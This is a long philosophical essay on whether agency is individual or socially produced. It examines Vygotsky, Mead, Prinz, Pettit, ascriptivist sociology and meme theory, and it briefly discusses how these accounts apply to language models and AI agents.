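# Whether Agency Originates in Individuals or Is Produced by Social Processes

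## What the question asks

Agency is the capacity to act for goals. It ranges from an animal moving toward food to a person who makes a promise and can later explain why she kept it. Philosophers, psychologists and anthropologists disagree about where the capacity comes from. Some think it belongs to each individual. Others think that people build it in one another through teaching and talk, or that a community grants it to its members as a status. Still others start with ideas and customs, which they describe as spreading through people almost as if they had goals of their own. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a new case in the dispute because they learned from human writing and now add to it.

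Some of the disagreement is about what "agency" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says that in a very broad sense agency is virtually everywhere, since any two things that affect each other may count as acting on each other. Philosophers more often mean the performance of intentional actions. In anthropology, Vorhölter's *Agency* (2024) cites as influential Laura Ahearn's definition, "the socio-culturally mediated capacity to act". This definition already includes society, so anyone who starts from it cannot later present the social origin of agency as a finding. Defining agency as "the capacity to act for goals" leaves open whether it originates in individuals or is produced by social processes.

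Suppose a woman has vowed before her congregation to eat nothing between dawn and sunset for a month. On the tenth day a colleague offers her lunch, and she declines.

### Three grades of agency

The lowest grade of agency is goal-directed action, which is behaviour that changes when its outcome loses value or when it stops producing that outcome. Before dawn the woman goes to the kitchen to eat. If the cupboard is empty she tries the shop, and if she is already full she stays in bed. Habits don't adjust in this way. At eleven, as on every working day, she reaches for the biscuit tin, although she doesn't intend to eat a biscuit.

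Goal-directed action does not require language or, on some accounts, a mind. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attribute "minimal agency" even to bacteria, which keep themselves alive by regulating how they interact with their surroundings.

A second grade is acting on intentions that one can report. The woman can say that she refused lunch because she is fasting. G. E. M. Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who shaped the modern philosophy of action, held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, with a goal and some view of how to reach it. On their account, one event can be intentional under one description and not under another. The woman intentionally refuses lunch to keep her fast, but if she also offends her colleague, she does that unintentionally. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the beliefs and desires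 needed to act intentionally, while other philosophers ascribe them to animals wherever that best explains what the animals do. Being able to report an intention is therefore a stricter test than having one. Researchers can ask people for their reasons, but people misreport them, and a program trained on human writing can produce a fluent report whether or not it has any intention.

At the third grade a person is answerable for what she does. The congregation can ask the woman to explain what she did and blame her if she can't. Being answerable for something takes more than causing it, since a small child can cause a great deal without being answerable for any of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. Similarly, if the woman eats ten minutes before sunset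 because her watch has stopped, she has caused the fast to be broken, but nobody who knows about the watch would blame her.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person answerable. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their own desires. For example, a woman may want to eat and also want not to act on her hunger. P. F. Strawson, in a 1962 paper, focused on the resentment and gratitude with which people respond to one another's good or ill will. Frankfurt's approach suits those who place agency inside the individual, while Strawson's better suits those who place it between people, but neither account settles where agency originates.

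Most agents that people think about have all three grades, so the grades are easy to confuse. O'Brien notes in *Intentional agency* that the intentional agents we consider are usually also persons or moral agents, and that those further features draw our attention. The confusion matters because even a good argument that answerability needs a community may show nothing about a hungry animal's search for food.

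### Four accounts of one fast

Individualism about agency is the view that agency is a property of an individual, which society may shape but does not create. On this view, the woman's fast comes from her decision. The idea goes back to Aristotle's account of self-movement, in which the source of the movement lies in the mover. In its most common modern form, an action is a movement that the agent's own desires, beliefs and intentions cause in the right way. TheCONDITION "in the right way" excludes cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. Similarly, if the woman's resolve to fast made her too nervous to swallow, her intention would cause her to eat nothing, but she would not be keeping a fast.

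Individualists need not claim that she invented the rule she follows. The closest real case is Saba Mahmood's study of a women's piety movement in Egypt, which Vorhölter summarises. The women worked hard to cultivate modesty and shyness, norms that kept them subordinate to men. Mahmood argued that they were still moral and political agents, because people can exercise agency in upholding a norm as well as in resisting it.

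The developmental claim is that individuals acquire agency, or its higher forms, only through dealings with other people. Lev Vygotsky, George Herbert Mead and Wolfgang Prinz defended versions of it. On this view, the woman can hold herself to a vow because others once held her to small promises and taught her to do the same. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes one way talk might contribute to this. People often have to state what they want more exactly than they want it. Once a person who keeps her word has stated a want, she has an interest in getting exactly what she said. Before the vow, the woman vaguely wished to be more devout. Now she wants to eat nothing before sunset on thirty particular days, and it is hard to see how she could have formed such an exact wish without language.

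Defenders of the ascription view go further and hold that being an agent consists in being treated as one by others, above all in being held to account. On this view, the woman is the author of her fast because her congregation holds her to it. A well-known precursor is H. L. A. Hart's 1949 essay, in which he argued that sentences such as "He did it" serve primarily to ascribe responsibility, not to describe an event. His evidence was the way people withdraw such sentences. If we learn that Smith hit a woman by accident while hammering in a nail, we no longer say without qualification that he hit her, though the physical facts are unchanged.

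Hart later disowned the essay in response to two objections from Peter Geach. The first was that people take no quasi-legal attitude to most deeds, and that Hart had been misled by an example that looks like an assault. The second was logical. Someone who says "If she ate at noon, she owes a meal to the poor" is not accusing the woman of anything. Yet "she ate at noon" must mean the same thing there as it does when asserted on its own, or one could not combine the two sentences to conclude that she owes a meal. Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, argues that Hart gave in too soon, since the logical objection defeats only one argument for his conclusion. Even so, Hart's thesis was about sentences, and it would take a further step to draw a conclusion about what an agent is.

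*A Unified Theory of Language* (2025) is bolder and less careful about that step. It claims that agency is a human innovation that does not exist in the animal world, and that its purpose in language is to make people responsible for acts, so that a group can assign praise and blame. The paper leaves open whether human minds changed or only human grammar. The claim about animals is at least arguable if "agency" means answerability, but it looks false if the word covers the lowest grade of agency.

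The last account is more about the fast than the woman. A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose own features affect how often it is copied. A chain letter is a replicator because the line telling the reader to send it to ten friends is one reason there are so many copies. Richard Dawkins named cultural replicators memes, and Susan Blackmore developed the idea. A host is a person or AI model that holds a meme and may pass it on; the word does not imply that the meme is harmful. On the meme view, the fast persists because people who fast teach others to do it. More people will probably take up a fast that ends each evening in a shared meal, with children present, than one that people observe in secret, regardless of how either affects those who fast.

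### Causing and constituting

The claim that society makes agents can mean that society causes them to exist, or that being an agent consists partly in social facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) illustrates the difference with a watch and a cocktail party. Human ideas are among the causes of watches, because watchmakers need the idea of a watch, but an object with exactly the works of a watch could, however improbably, have always lain on some heath. A cocktail party could not exist without people's ideas, because part of being a cocktail party, as John Searle put it, is that people think it is one.

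The same distinction applies to capacities. A teacher causes a child's ability to swim, and the child can still swim after the teacher leaves. A club treasurer's power to sign cheques consists in the club's recognition of her signature, so it ends as soon as the club votes her out, though nothing in her has changed. This suggests a rough test, which is whether a person would lose the capacity if the other people were removed. The test needs some care, because years of isolation may also weaken a capacity that other people only helped to cause. A swimmer who stops practising gets worse, for example, even though practice was only a cause of her skill.

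If the woman spends the second week of her vow alone on an island, an individualist will say that she can keep her fast there as well as anywhere. A defender of the ascription view has to say that her standing as an agent has lapsed, or that it depends on what her congregation would say if they knew, or that it depends on her having learned to treat herself as an agent, as they would. The last reply places the source of her agency back inside her, which removes most of what made the view distinctive.

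It also helps to distinguish a person's capacity to act from what she does with it. She can go without food in private, but a vow before a congregation requires other people, as a cocktail party does. Even a thoroughly social act like the vow may express a capacity that is not itself made of social facts.

### Which of the accounts conflict

Individualism and the developmental claim can both be true, because individualism concerns what agency is and the developmental claim concerns how people come to have it. In the swimming example, the ability is wholly the swimmer's own even though it is wholly the result of teaching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea Westlund made the corresponding point about autonomy, that most traditional accounts can accept that relationships are causally necessary for it and conflict only with the view that relationships are part of what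 autonomy is. A stronger individualism, which holds that a human being would grow into a full agent without any dealings with others, does conflict with the developmental claim. But that is also a claim about development, and individualists can drop it without giving up their view of what agency is.

Individualism and the ascription view conflict when both are about the same grade of agency. They imply opposite conclusions about the woman on the island, and about a woman whom everybody wrongly believes to be fasting. But someone could be an individualist about goal-directed action and hold the ascription view about answerability, and this mixed position may be more plausible than either view alone.

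The developmental claim is compatible with the ascription view, since holding children to account might first give them a capacity and later a standing. It is also compatible with the meme view, since the lessons that taught the woman self-command may also have passed on the fast. The meme view and individualism address different questions, namely why the custom lasts for centuries and why this woman refused this lunch. They conflict only if the meme theorist adds that her deciding is nothing more than the copying of ideas. If the theorist instead says that the fast is itself an agent, that claim conflicts with the ascription view, because nobody holds a fast to account.

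### The intentional stance, language models and personas

Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what an object will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs. The woman believes that the sun sets at eight and wants to keep her vow, so she will refuse food at one and start cooking at half past seven. This prediction requires no knowledge of her brain. Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics and what a thing is made of, and the design stance, which uses what a thing is built to do, as when one expects an alarm clock to ring at the hour set. He thought that the intentional stance works on clams, chess computers and, more modestly, thermostats. He also argued, controversially,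 that anything whose behaviour one can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

Dennett's view differs from the ascription view, though the two are easily confused. His test is whether predictions made by taking the stance towards a system would succeed, which is an objective matter and doesn't depend on whether anyone actually takes the stance or blames the system for anything. Many philosophers also require inner states that really represent the world. They can cite a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers described moving shapes in a film as having wishes and beliefs, because people's readiness to see an agent is weak evidence that one is there.

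A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train further to act as an assistant. A persona is the character that the model presents in a conversation, and one network can present many. If a user asks for the diary of a woman on the tenth day of a fast, the model will produce a convincing narrator who is hungry and determined, although no one has fasted. A question about whether "the AI" has goals may therefore be about the network or the character, and the answers may differ.

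Researchers disagree about taking the intentional stance toward AI systems. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, adopts it as a method of prediction, without claiming that the agents are conscious. *AI and World Models* (2026) treats the same habit in ordinary users as a dangerous misconception. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the forms of agency people attribute to them. Theorists also do not all put the grades of agency in the same order. By Dennett's test, nothing obvious prevents a machine from having intentional agency, while Barandiaran and colleagues, who require a metabolism, deny machines the minimal agency that they grant to bacteria.

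### What evidence could decide

The developmental claim is the most open to refutation by experiment because it contains the word "only". One clear case of a creature that has the relevant capacity but never had the required dealings with others would refute the claim for that grade of agency. Studies of animals and infants can supply such cases, and comparisons between children with different upbringings can show which kinds of dealings matter.

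Testing the meme view requires evidence on whether features of a custom predict its spread after accounting for its benefits to the people who practice it. A fast that makes people healthier, for example, would spread under any theory. Relevant evidence can come from experiments in which people pass material along a chain, historical records of burdensome customs, and now groups of language models that read one another's output.

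Individualism is partly an empirical view, because evidence that intentions never cause anything would undermine it. Some people drew radical conclusions of this kind from Benjamin Libet's experiments on brain activity and decision in the 1980s, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these conclusions are widely thought to rest on faulty conceptual and empirical grounds.

The ascription view is also partly empirical, since what speakers are doing when they say "she did it" is a matter of fact about speakers, as Duarte d'Almeida notes of claims of this type. Field studies show that communities assign agency differently. In the Samoan councils that Alessandro Duranti observed, members attend to what a person in a given role ought to do or has promised, and seldom speculate about motives. Ascriptions also shift within one country. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999,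 Americans who commented in public almost never held the two shooters solely responsible. These findings show how people assign agency, but they leave the ascription view's defenders with an awkward choice. They can say that the shooters were less fully agents because commentators also blamed the parents and gun culture, or they can admit that ascriptions can be mistaken, in which case something other than the ascription determines whether it is true.

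No experiment alone can settle that choice. Two philosophers could agree on every fact about the woman's brain, her upbringing and her congregation, and still disagree about whether she would be an agent if nobody held her to anything, because they disagree about what counts as agency. Facts still matter, since investigation sometimes overturns what people thought a word stood for. Chemists found out that water is H2O, and some philosophers argue that inquiry could similarly show that a kind everyone thought natural is a product of social practice. But the chemists' result counted as a discovery about what water is only because people already agreed that "water" names whatever stuff fills the rivers and lakes, and there is no such agreement yet about "agent".

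## Arguments that agency comes from social interaction

People who trace agency to social interaction usually argue in one of two ways. Some argue that children learn to do for themselves, and to themselves, what other people first did to them or with them. Others examine the meaning of the word "agent" and conclude that to call something an agent is to describe how people treat it. Evidence about children is highly relevant to the first argument but hardly relevant to the second, so either could fail without weakening the other.

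### From other people's commands to self-control

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, wanted to know how people come to direct their own attention, memory and conduct. In *Concrete Human Psychology* (1986), notes he wrote in 1929, he stated a general law that every function in a child's cultural development appears twice, first between people and then within the child. His simplest example is pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away. The mother sees the outstretched hand and takes it as an instruction. In time the baby holds out a hand to get that response. The gesture therefore means something to the mother before it does to the baby.

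Vygotsky explained the will in the same way. Following the French psychologist Pierre Janet, he supposed that words began as commands that one person used to make another act. A child who has learned to obey "Wait!" can later say it to herself and obey. Vygotsky compared the result to an overseer and a slave combined in one person. On this account, when the woman who vowed to fast tells herself at noon to hold out until sunset, she is treating herself as her parents once treated her. Similarly, Vygotsky thought that children learn to reason by arguing with each other, whereas earlier psychologists had assumed that children argue because each already has thoughts that clash with the other's.

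Vygotsky's argument has two premises. The first is that people cannot act on themselves directly. They need a sign, such as a word or a knot in a handkerchief, to keep their minds on a dull task or remember an errand. The second is that signs come from other people, who use them on a child before the child can use them on anyone. If both premises are true, deliberate self-control can develop only after social interaction. The second premise is hard to dispute when the signs are words. The first is much less secure, and Vygotsky asserts it in his notes without arguing for it.

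The law is also limited to what Vygotsky called higher functions; he left the lower ones to biology. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934) he granted that apes have forms of both speech and intellect, though the two are unconnected. Even the baby in his example is reaching for something before the mother responds. Michael Tomasello, whose account of agency begins with animals, likewise puts goal-directed action long before human society. Vygotsky's argument is therefore about the higher grades of agency.

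Vygotsky's best-known evidence comes from children who talk aloud to nobody. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had found that 44 to 47 percent of the talk he recorded from six-year-olds was of this kind, which he called egocentric. He thought it did nothing useful and expected it to die away as children became more sociable. Vygotsky suspected that children used it to help themselves. As he reported in *Thinking and Speaking*, he set up activities much like Piaget's but added obstacles. A child who was about to draw would find no paper, or no pencil of the right colour. The share of egocentric talk almost doubled. One child worked out aloud that a red pencil would do instead of a blue one, because the red would darken when wet. Another, a boy aged five and a half, broke his pencil point while drawing a streetcar. He muttered "It's broken," picked up watercolours and began a picture of a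 streetcar after an accident.

Vygotsky also noticed that the timing of this talk changed. At first it came at the end or a turning point of an action, later in the middle, and finally at the start, where it could serve as a plan. Older children often studied a problem in silence, but when the researchers asked what they had been thinking, their answers resembled what younger children said aloud. Vygotsky inferred that egocentric talk turns into silent thought, whereas Piaget believed that it dies away.

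Later researchers have confirmed that children talk to themselves more when a task is hard. Duncan and Pratt (1997), in *Microgenetic Change in the Quantity and Quality of Preschoolers' Private Speech*, cite several earlier experiments with this result and report another. Forty Ontario children, about five years old, folded paper into shapes and put picture cards into story order while the experimenter sat behind a screen. They talked to themselves more when an item was difficult or new, and less as the same items were repeated in a second and third session.

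The change in timing has been harder to find. Several studies that compared children of different ages found no growth in planning talk. Duncan and Pratt suspected that this was partly because most researchers had sorted remarks by their content, which is impossible when a child mumbles. They instead recorded whether each remark came before the act it went with. On the paper-folding items, the share that came before rose from session to session. That supports Vygotsky, but they observed practice over a few days, and his theory is about development over years.

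Even if all of Vygotsky's observations are right, they show that children use speech to manage difficult tasks but leave open whether children got the ability to manage themselves from other people. Kohlberg and colleagues (1968) set out to test Piaget against Vygotsky and came to think that there is more than one kind of egocentric speech, so the two theories are not direct alternatives. A better test of Vygotsky's law would compare children whom adults had spoken to in different ways. The case of the boy with the broken pencil also fits Vygotsky's account slightly awkwardly, because the boy had already responded to failure by pressing harder before he said a word.

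### Mead and Prinz on seeing oneself as others do

In *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), which an editor assembled from lecture notes after his death, the American philosopher George Herbert Mead argued that a person acquires a self by taking other people's attitudes towards her, and so becoming an object to herself. Speech makes this possible because a speaker hears her own words much as her listeners do. In Mead's example, someone who asks another person to fetch a chair for a visitor arouses the same tendency in herself, and gets the chair if the other person is slow.

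Mead thought that children extend this ability through play. A small child plays one role at a time, such as a shopkeeper and then a customer. In an organised game like baseball, she has to keep in mind what all the other players expect of her at once. Mead called the attitude of the whole group the "generalized other". Someone who can take this attitude towards herself can ask what people in general would think of what she is about to do, and so can hold herself to account before anyone else does.

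Mead thought the self included more than attitudes copied from other people. He called the attitudes a person has taken over the "me", and her response to them, which even she cannot fully predict, the "I". An individualist will ask where the "I" comes from, since something has to do the responding. Mead also accepted that animals without selves act on one another, as when two dogs circle before a fight and each adjusts to the other's movements. His theory explains how a person might come to hold herself accountable better than it explains how she came to act at all.

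The German psychologist Wolfgang Prinz argues in *Open Minds* (2012) that children get their intentions, and not just their idea of themselves, from social interaction. In a 2013 review of the book, Olle Blomberg sets out the sequence, which begins with a child whose behaviour is wholly a response to the situation in front of her. She may reach skilfully for a cup, but no representation of a goal guides her hand.

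The child then starts to explain what adults do by supposing that they have plans and intentions, which works well because they do. Meanwhile, the adults copy her movements or complete what she seems to have begun, in exchanges that Prinz calls mirror games. Because they respond to her as they would to someone with intentions, she comes to see her own behaviour as they see it, and explains it by intentions, as she had previously explained only theirs. Finally, her representations of intentions, which she had so far used only to explain behaviour, begin to produce it. Prinz thinks she becomes a full intentional agent only at this point.

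Many psychologists think that we understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place. Prinz argues the reverse, that we understand others first and then apply that understanding to ourselves. This order would fit Cecilia Heyes's proposal that mindreading is a cognitive gadget, which children learn from others in the same way that they learn to read. Prinz's argument also draws on his earlier common coding theory, which holds that the brain represents an action in the same format whether one sees it or performs it. This would explain why people find it easier to make a movement that they have just watched someone else make.

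Blomberg calls the proposal fascinating but criticizes it on two points. First, Prinz hardly explains the last step, in which a child's prediction of her own action becomes a command to act. Predicting that she will reach for a cup does not make her reach for it. Blomberg can see roughly how a common code might allow this step, but Prinz adds little. Second, Prinz shows only that his account is possible. He calls it a "hypothetical scenario", leaves most of the experimental work to the footnotes and rarely compares his theory with its rivals, which surprised Blomberg because Prinz is a distinguished experimenter.

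The missing explanation matters because agency is supposed to appear at the last step. If that step fails, Prinz has described only how a child comes to think of herself as an agent, and she may have been one all along. For example, an infant too young to interpret her own behaviour might still stop reaching for a toy that no longer interests her. That would be goal-directed action before the mirroring that Prinz thinks produces it.

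### Pettit's imagined speakers

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit makes the most detailed recent argument of this kind. In *When minds converse*, Pettit (2025) argues that our minds are special because we can speak, rather than the other way round. He tries to show that six human capacities, including judgement, reasoning and the capacity to hold people to shared values, could each begin as a skill in conversation that speakers then apply to themselves. In a thought experiment, he imagines "humanoids", who resemble human beings and depend on one another to survive but have no language. He then gives them a simple language and works out what they would probably do with it.

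In a 2025 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Pettit outlined the main steps. One humanoid asks another, who is standing on higher ground, what the animal in the distance is. To answer, the second has to look carefully, and so she learns something she did not know either. Humanoids would soon notice that they gain from answering questions as well as from asking them. After that, one might well ask herself a question and try to answer it. Pettit calls this thinking. He says that a dog's beliefs change as it runs about, but the dog does not set out to form a belief.

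Pettit's account of responsibility starts from excuses. A humanoid who says "I think I'm going to the game" and then stays away can plead that she misread her own mind. If she says "I'm going", she gives up that excuse, though she can still say she changed her mind. If she says "I promise to go", she gives up both. She has a motive to do so, because listeners will trust her more. A listener who fears she will break a promise can encourage her beforehand by saying "You can do it." If she breaks it, he can say "You could have done it", which Pettit thinks amounts to holding her responsible. Eventually she makes promises to herself and reproaches herself when she breaks them. By then she has something like a conscience, and Pettit thinks she is close to being a person.

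Pettit goes further than Vygotsky or Mead by deriving answerability without presupposing it. He assumes only speakers who want others to rely on them. But the humanoids he imagines have desires, cooperate and act intentionally before they can speak, so he has not derived all of agency from conversation.

Jerry Fodor raised a well-known difficulty for theories that put language before thought. To learn a word, people must already be able to represent what it stands for, so they can't get that ability from learning words. O'Madagain (2026), in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, argues that Pettit avoids this difficulty. If one hunter says the deer are in the valley and another says they are on the mountain, they can't hunt together until they settle the matter, so each has a reason to look for evidence. Their disagreement creates a need for judgement, roughly as a cold climate creates a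 need for thick fur, but it doesn't have to supply the ability to judge.

This reply allows that the need might arise in other ways. O'Madagain and colleagues gave three- and five-year-olds two conflicting clues about where a marble was. The three-year-olds mostly went by the latest clue and did not check. When the conflict was with a partner, who had received a different clue and chosen a different place, children were more likely to look again. This result fits Pettit's view very well. But great apes in the same experiment checked again when their own clues conflicted and largely ignored a partner who disagreed. A hunter who pauses over conflicting signs of prey will eat more often than one who doesn't, even if she has nobody to argue with. O'Madagain concludes that there may be several routes to judgement, only one of them social. This counts against the claim that judgement comes only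 from conversation. It doesn't affect Pettit's account of promising, because the apes were looking for a reward and had made no promises.

### Agency as a status that others grant

Sociologists have long argued about "structure and agency", or how far society determines what individuals do. Max Weber started from individuals who act for reasons, and regarded a state or a firm as a pattern in their actions. Émile Durkheim started from the group. He pointed out that suicide rates differ between countries and stay fairly steady within each, even though suicide seems a very private decision. Anthony Giddens tried to settle the debate by arguing that structure and agency produce each other. For example, a speaker needs the grammar of her language to say something new, and by speaking she helps to keep that grammar in use. In a passage that Vorhölter quotes, Giddens writes that society is created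 afresh "by the participants in every social encounter". All three disagreed about what shapes people's actions but assumed that there are people who act, an assumption that defenders of the ascription view question.

Some writers cited in support of the view that agency comes from social interaction make a weaker claim. Laura Ahearn, a linguistic anthropologist, wrote in 2001 that it is not useful to speak of people as having more or less agency, because agency is not a quantity that anyone can measure. She wanted researchers to study how it varies with time and place. Languages, for example, differ in how they describe actions. A Samoan speaker who reports that a boy broke a window marks the boy as the doer with a small extra word, while an English speaker can say that the window broke without mentioning the boy. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, takes the opposite approach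 and compares systems by how far they pursue goals, plan ahead and act for reasons, among other abilities. Ahearn's remark is good advice for fieldwork, but differences in how people talk about agency don't show that systems can't be compared on these abilities.

The work of the French sociologist Bruno Latour supports this view less clearly. He counted as an actor anything that makes a difference to what happens, including a hammer, a basket and a door closer. Susanne Krasmann similarly writes that agency means making a difference and requires no motives or intention. Latour wanted sociologists to notice how much of social life depends on things, and a door closer does replace a porter. But it shuts the door whether or not anybody regards it as an actor, so his definition doesn't make agency depend on people ascribing it. Nor has he shown that the closer acts for a goal, since it doesn't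 try another way to shut the door if someone wedges it open.

Monica Casper, a feminist sociologist, objected in 1994 that attributing agency to things can draw attention away from the people responsible for them. Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber had a similar concern about autonomous weapons. They argued in 2016 that autonomy is an effect of how people talk about humans and machines and of the practices that join the two, rather than a capacity inside the weapon.

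Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, state the ascription view most plainly. They describe agency as a social status, a licence to act that people grant and then monitor. The comparison is helpful, but it also supports an objection. A driving licence is a status, but an examiner grants it after checking whether the candidate can drive, and some people without licences drive very well. If communities license agents because of what those agents can do, an individualist will say that agency is the ability, which the agents had before they were licensed. Anicker and colleagues sort agents partly by the abilities that people attribute to them, and people can attribute abilities wrongly.

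### The quarrel over "increasing agency"

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle apply the ascription view to artificial intelligence research. They borrow a scheme from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. A flexible agent can control its behaviour, design it to achieve something, and foresee how others will react. An agent is accountable when others praise or blame it, recognise its right to act, or hold it to a duty.

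Timaite and Castelle studied how AI researchers understood agency by searching for highly cited papers from the mid-1990s on, following citations to and from those papers, and selecting a few definitions they considered exemplary. They then checked each definition against the scheme. All six definitions in their 1990s comparison cover control and design. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's covers anything under accountability, since he expects an agent to return the favour when another has helped it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition is more typical. It describes an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors.

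Timaite and Castelle conclude that the concept of agency in this research was incoherent. Their evidence shows that some influential authors left accountability out, but it can't show how common this was, because they chose the definitions as examples. Leaving accountability out is also not a contradiction, just as an engineer can define a driver without mentioning traffic law. Timaite and Castelle themselves say that the concept is incoherent *if* one takes accountability to be fundamental, which an individualist denies. They would find it even harder to explain flexibility, the other half of their scheme, because a solitary animal could control its behaviour and design it to some end.

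Timaite and Castelle also object to the claim that AI systems have "increasing agency", a phrase Alan Chan and colleagues used in a 2023 paper on the harms such systems might do. Researchers at OpenAI wrote in the same year of "agenticness" as a potentially helpful property. Timaite and Castelle argue, as Ahearn does, that agency does not come in amounts. They also think the phrase is convenient for AI companies, because a company can blame its model for damage if the public believes the model acts on its own. They warn that granting AI systems legal personhood would invite "agency washing", in which firms escape liability for what their products do.

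This suspicion about motives is reasonable, but a convenient claim can still be true. Blame also doesn't have to shift in the way Timaite and Castelle fear. The law makes employers pay for much of what their employees do, and no one supposes that employees lack agency. Chan and colleagues said explicitly that recognising agency in a system does not shift responsibility away from people. Experiments are needed to test whether the public reasons as Timaite and Castelle expect. One that they mention in a footnote suggests otherwise, because people tend to look for a human to hold accountable when a robot causes harm.

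Timaite and Castelle face another difficulty in explaining research that tests language models for deception. The researchers, they argue, treat the model as an agent before the test begins, so by the relational theory it is an agent, though only for them. But then the researchers are not mistaken to treat it as one. Timaite and Castelle's best reply is to require more than the opinion of a few people. They predict that talk of AI agency will make sense once people or the law consistently hold the systems to account, and they cite California, which has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. Agency would then be a public status, and an individual could be wrong about who has it, though the public as a whole still could not.

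### The regress objection

Individualists think that even a whole public can be wrong about whether someone acted. In a 1971 paper, Donald Davidson imagined a man who deliberately empties his cup, thinking it holds tea, and so spills coffee. If someone jogs his arm instead, spilling the coffee is not something he does. Onlookers may blame him in both cases or in neither. For Davidson, the difference is that the man intended to do something in the first case, and what onlookers say does not determine whether he had that intention.

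John Searle made a related point about understanding. In his "Chinese room", a man who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for matching symbols, and his replies convince Chinese readers outside that he understands the language. Timaite and Castelle respond that philosophers in this tradition take the human being for granted as their model, and they cite critics who fear that a standard drawn from adults will exclude children. That is a fair complaint against a demanding definition of agency, but an individualist can answer it by lowering the standard, without making agency depend on what other people think.

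Another objection starts from Searle's remark that cocktail parties depend on what people think. What the guests think is a fact about their minds, and it can't in turn depend on someone treating them as having minds, or the explanation would never start. The view that agency comes from other agents faces the same regress, since someone must apparently already be an agent before she can mirror a child or hold a neighbour to account.

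For the developmental claim, this problem is historical. The adults in Prinz's sequence have already been through it themselves, so the sequence can explain how children become agents today but not how the first agents arose. The natural reply is that they arose gradually. No one taught the first speakers a full language, but each generation passed on a little more than it had received, and every child now learns a full language from other people. Self-control and the vocabulary of intentions could have built up in the same way.

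Prinz, who applies his theory to the history of the species as well as to children, could give a more surprising reply, that the first interpreters may have been wrong. Creatures without intentions might have attributed intentions to their neighbours, found that this helped them predict what the neighbours would do, and then come to have intentions by applying the same idea to themselves. The reply is ingenious, but it leaves open why a false theory predicted so well. If the neighbours behaved enough like creatures with goals for the theory to be useful, then by Dennett's test they already had goals. Prinz could insist that real intentions are a particular kind of representation inside the head, which those neighbours lacked, but he would then be relying on the last step of his sequence, which Blomberg found he had barely explained.

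The regress is a more serious problem for the ascription view, because there it doesn't depend on history. If a woman is an agent only because her neighbours hold her to account, the neighbours would have to be agents too, since holding someone to account looks like an action. Someone would then have to have made them agents. Anicker and colleagues write that "not all entities can grant agency", so they need to explain what qualifies the ones that can.

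One answer is that people make each other agents at the same time, just as two people become friends at the same time. But each friend could already like and trust someone before they met. Similarly, mutual recognition can give creatures a new standing only if they can already recognise one another, so it can't be the source of that ability.

The ascription view is stronger if its defenders claim only that answerability comes from ascription and concede that the lower grades of agency do not. Creatures that pursue goals, resent injuries and feel grateful for help could begin to hold one another to account even if none of them had ever been answerable before. This account is not circular, and Pettit's story about promises suggests how it might have happened. But defenders who accept it can no longer say, as Timaite and Castelle do, that agency is meaningless without accountability.

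Another way to avoid the regress is to change the question. Anicker and colleagues say at one point that they want to know when people start to treat something as an agent, rather than what agency really is. Sociologists can investigate that without settling what an agent is. But then they aren't disagreeing with Davidson, who was asking about the man with the cup rather than the people watching him.

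## The argument that ideas act through the people who hold them

Another way to explain what people do is to ask why their ideas became common. Some writers who take this approach conclude that people are, to some degree, instruments of their ideas.

The argument contains three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that ideas sometimes spread for reasons other than benefiting the people who hold them. A stronger claim is that it is useful to describe ideas as if they had interests, just as we might say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. The strongest is that ideas really are agents, and that they produce the self that seems to choose among them. Someone can accept that harmful ideas spread without accepting either of the stronger claims.

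### From Cloak's instructions to Dawkins's viruses

F. T. Cloak, an American anthropologist, compared culture to a parasite a year before Dawkins introduced the word "meme". He called the unit of culture an "instruction", meaning whatever in a person's nervous system produces a particular behaviour. The blog post *Ted Cloak* (2012) quotes a passage from his 1975 paper that probably inspired Dawkins. A cold virus makes its host sneeze, which spreads the virus but does nothing for the host. Cloak thought some cultural instructions work the same way. Others help their carriers, but he wrote that even then "we work for them".

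A year later, *The Evolutionary Success of Altruism and Urban Social Order* (Cloak, 1976) explained how a harmful instruction could last. Cloak imagined that he had a bad habit and that his neighbour, who lacked it, had more children. Some of the neighbour's children would pick up the habit by watching Cloak's family, keep it because it was pleasant, and pass it on. A gene for the same habit could not spread this way, because genes reach only a carrier's descendants. Cloak also defined benefit without mentioning anyone's wishes, saying that behaviour benefits an instruction if the instruction ends up in more places than it otherwise would have.

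Dawkins (1976) made the idea famous in *Memes*, the last chapter of the first edition of *The Selfish Gene*. His examples of memes included tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots. He complained that biologists who asked how religion helped people to survive had overlooked the possibility that a cultural trait may have evolved "simply because it is advantageous to itself". He thought the threat of hell fire, for example, had probably lasted because it made such a deep impression on those who heard it. Although it was very effective at keeping people obedient, he doubted that priests were clever enough to have designed it for that purpose. Similarly, a gene for celibacy would normally die out, but the custom might spread if priests without families had more time to influence boys.

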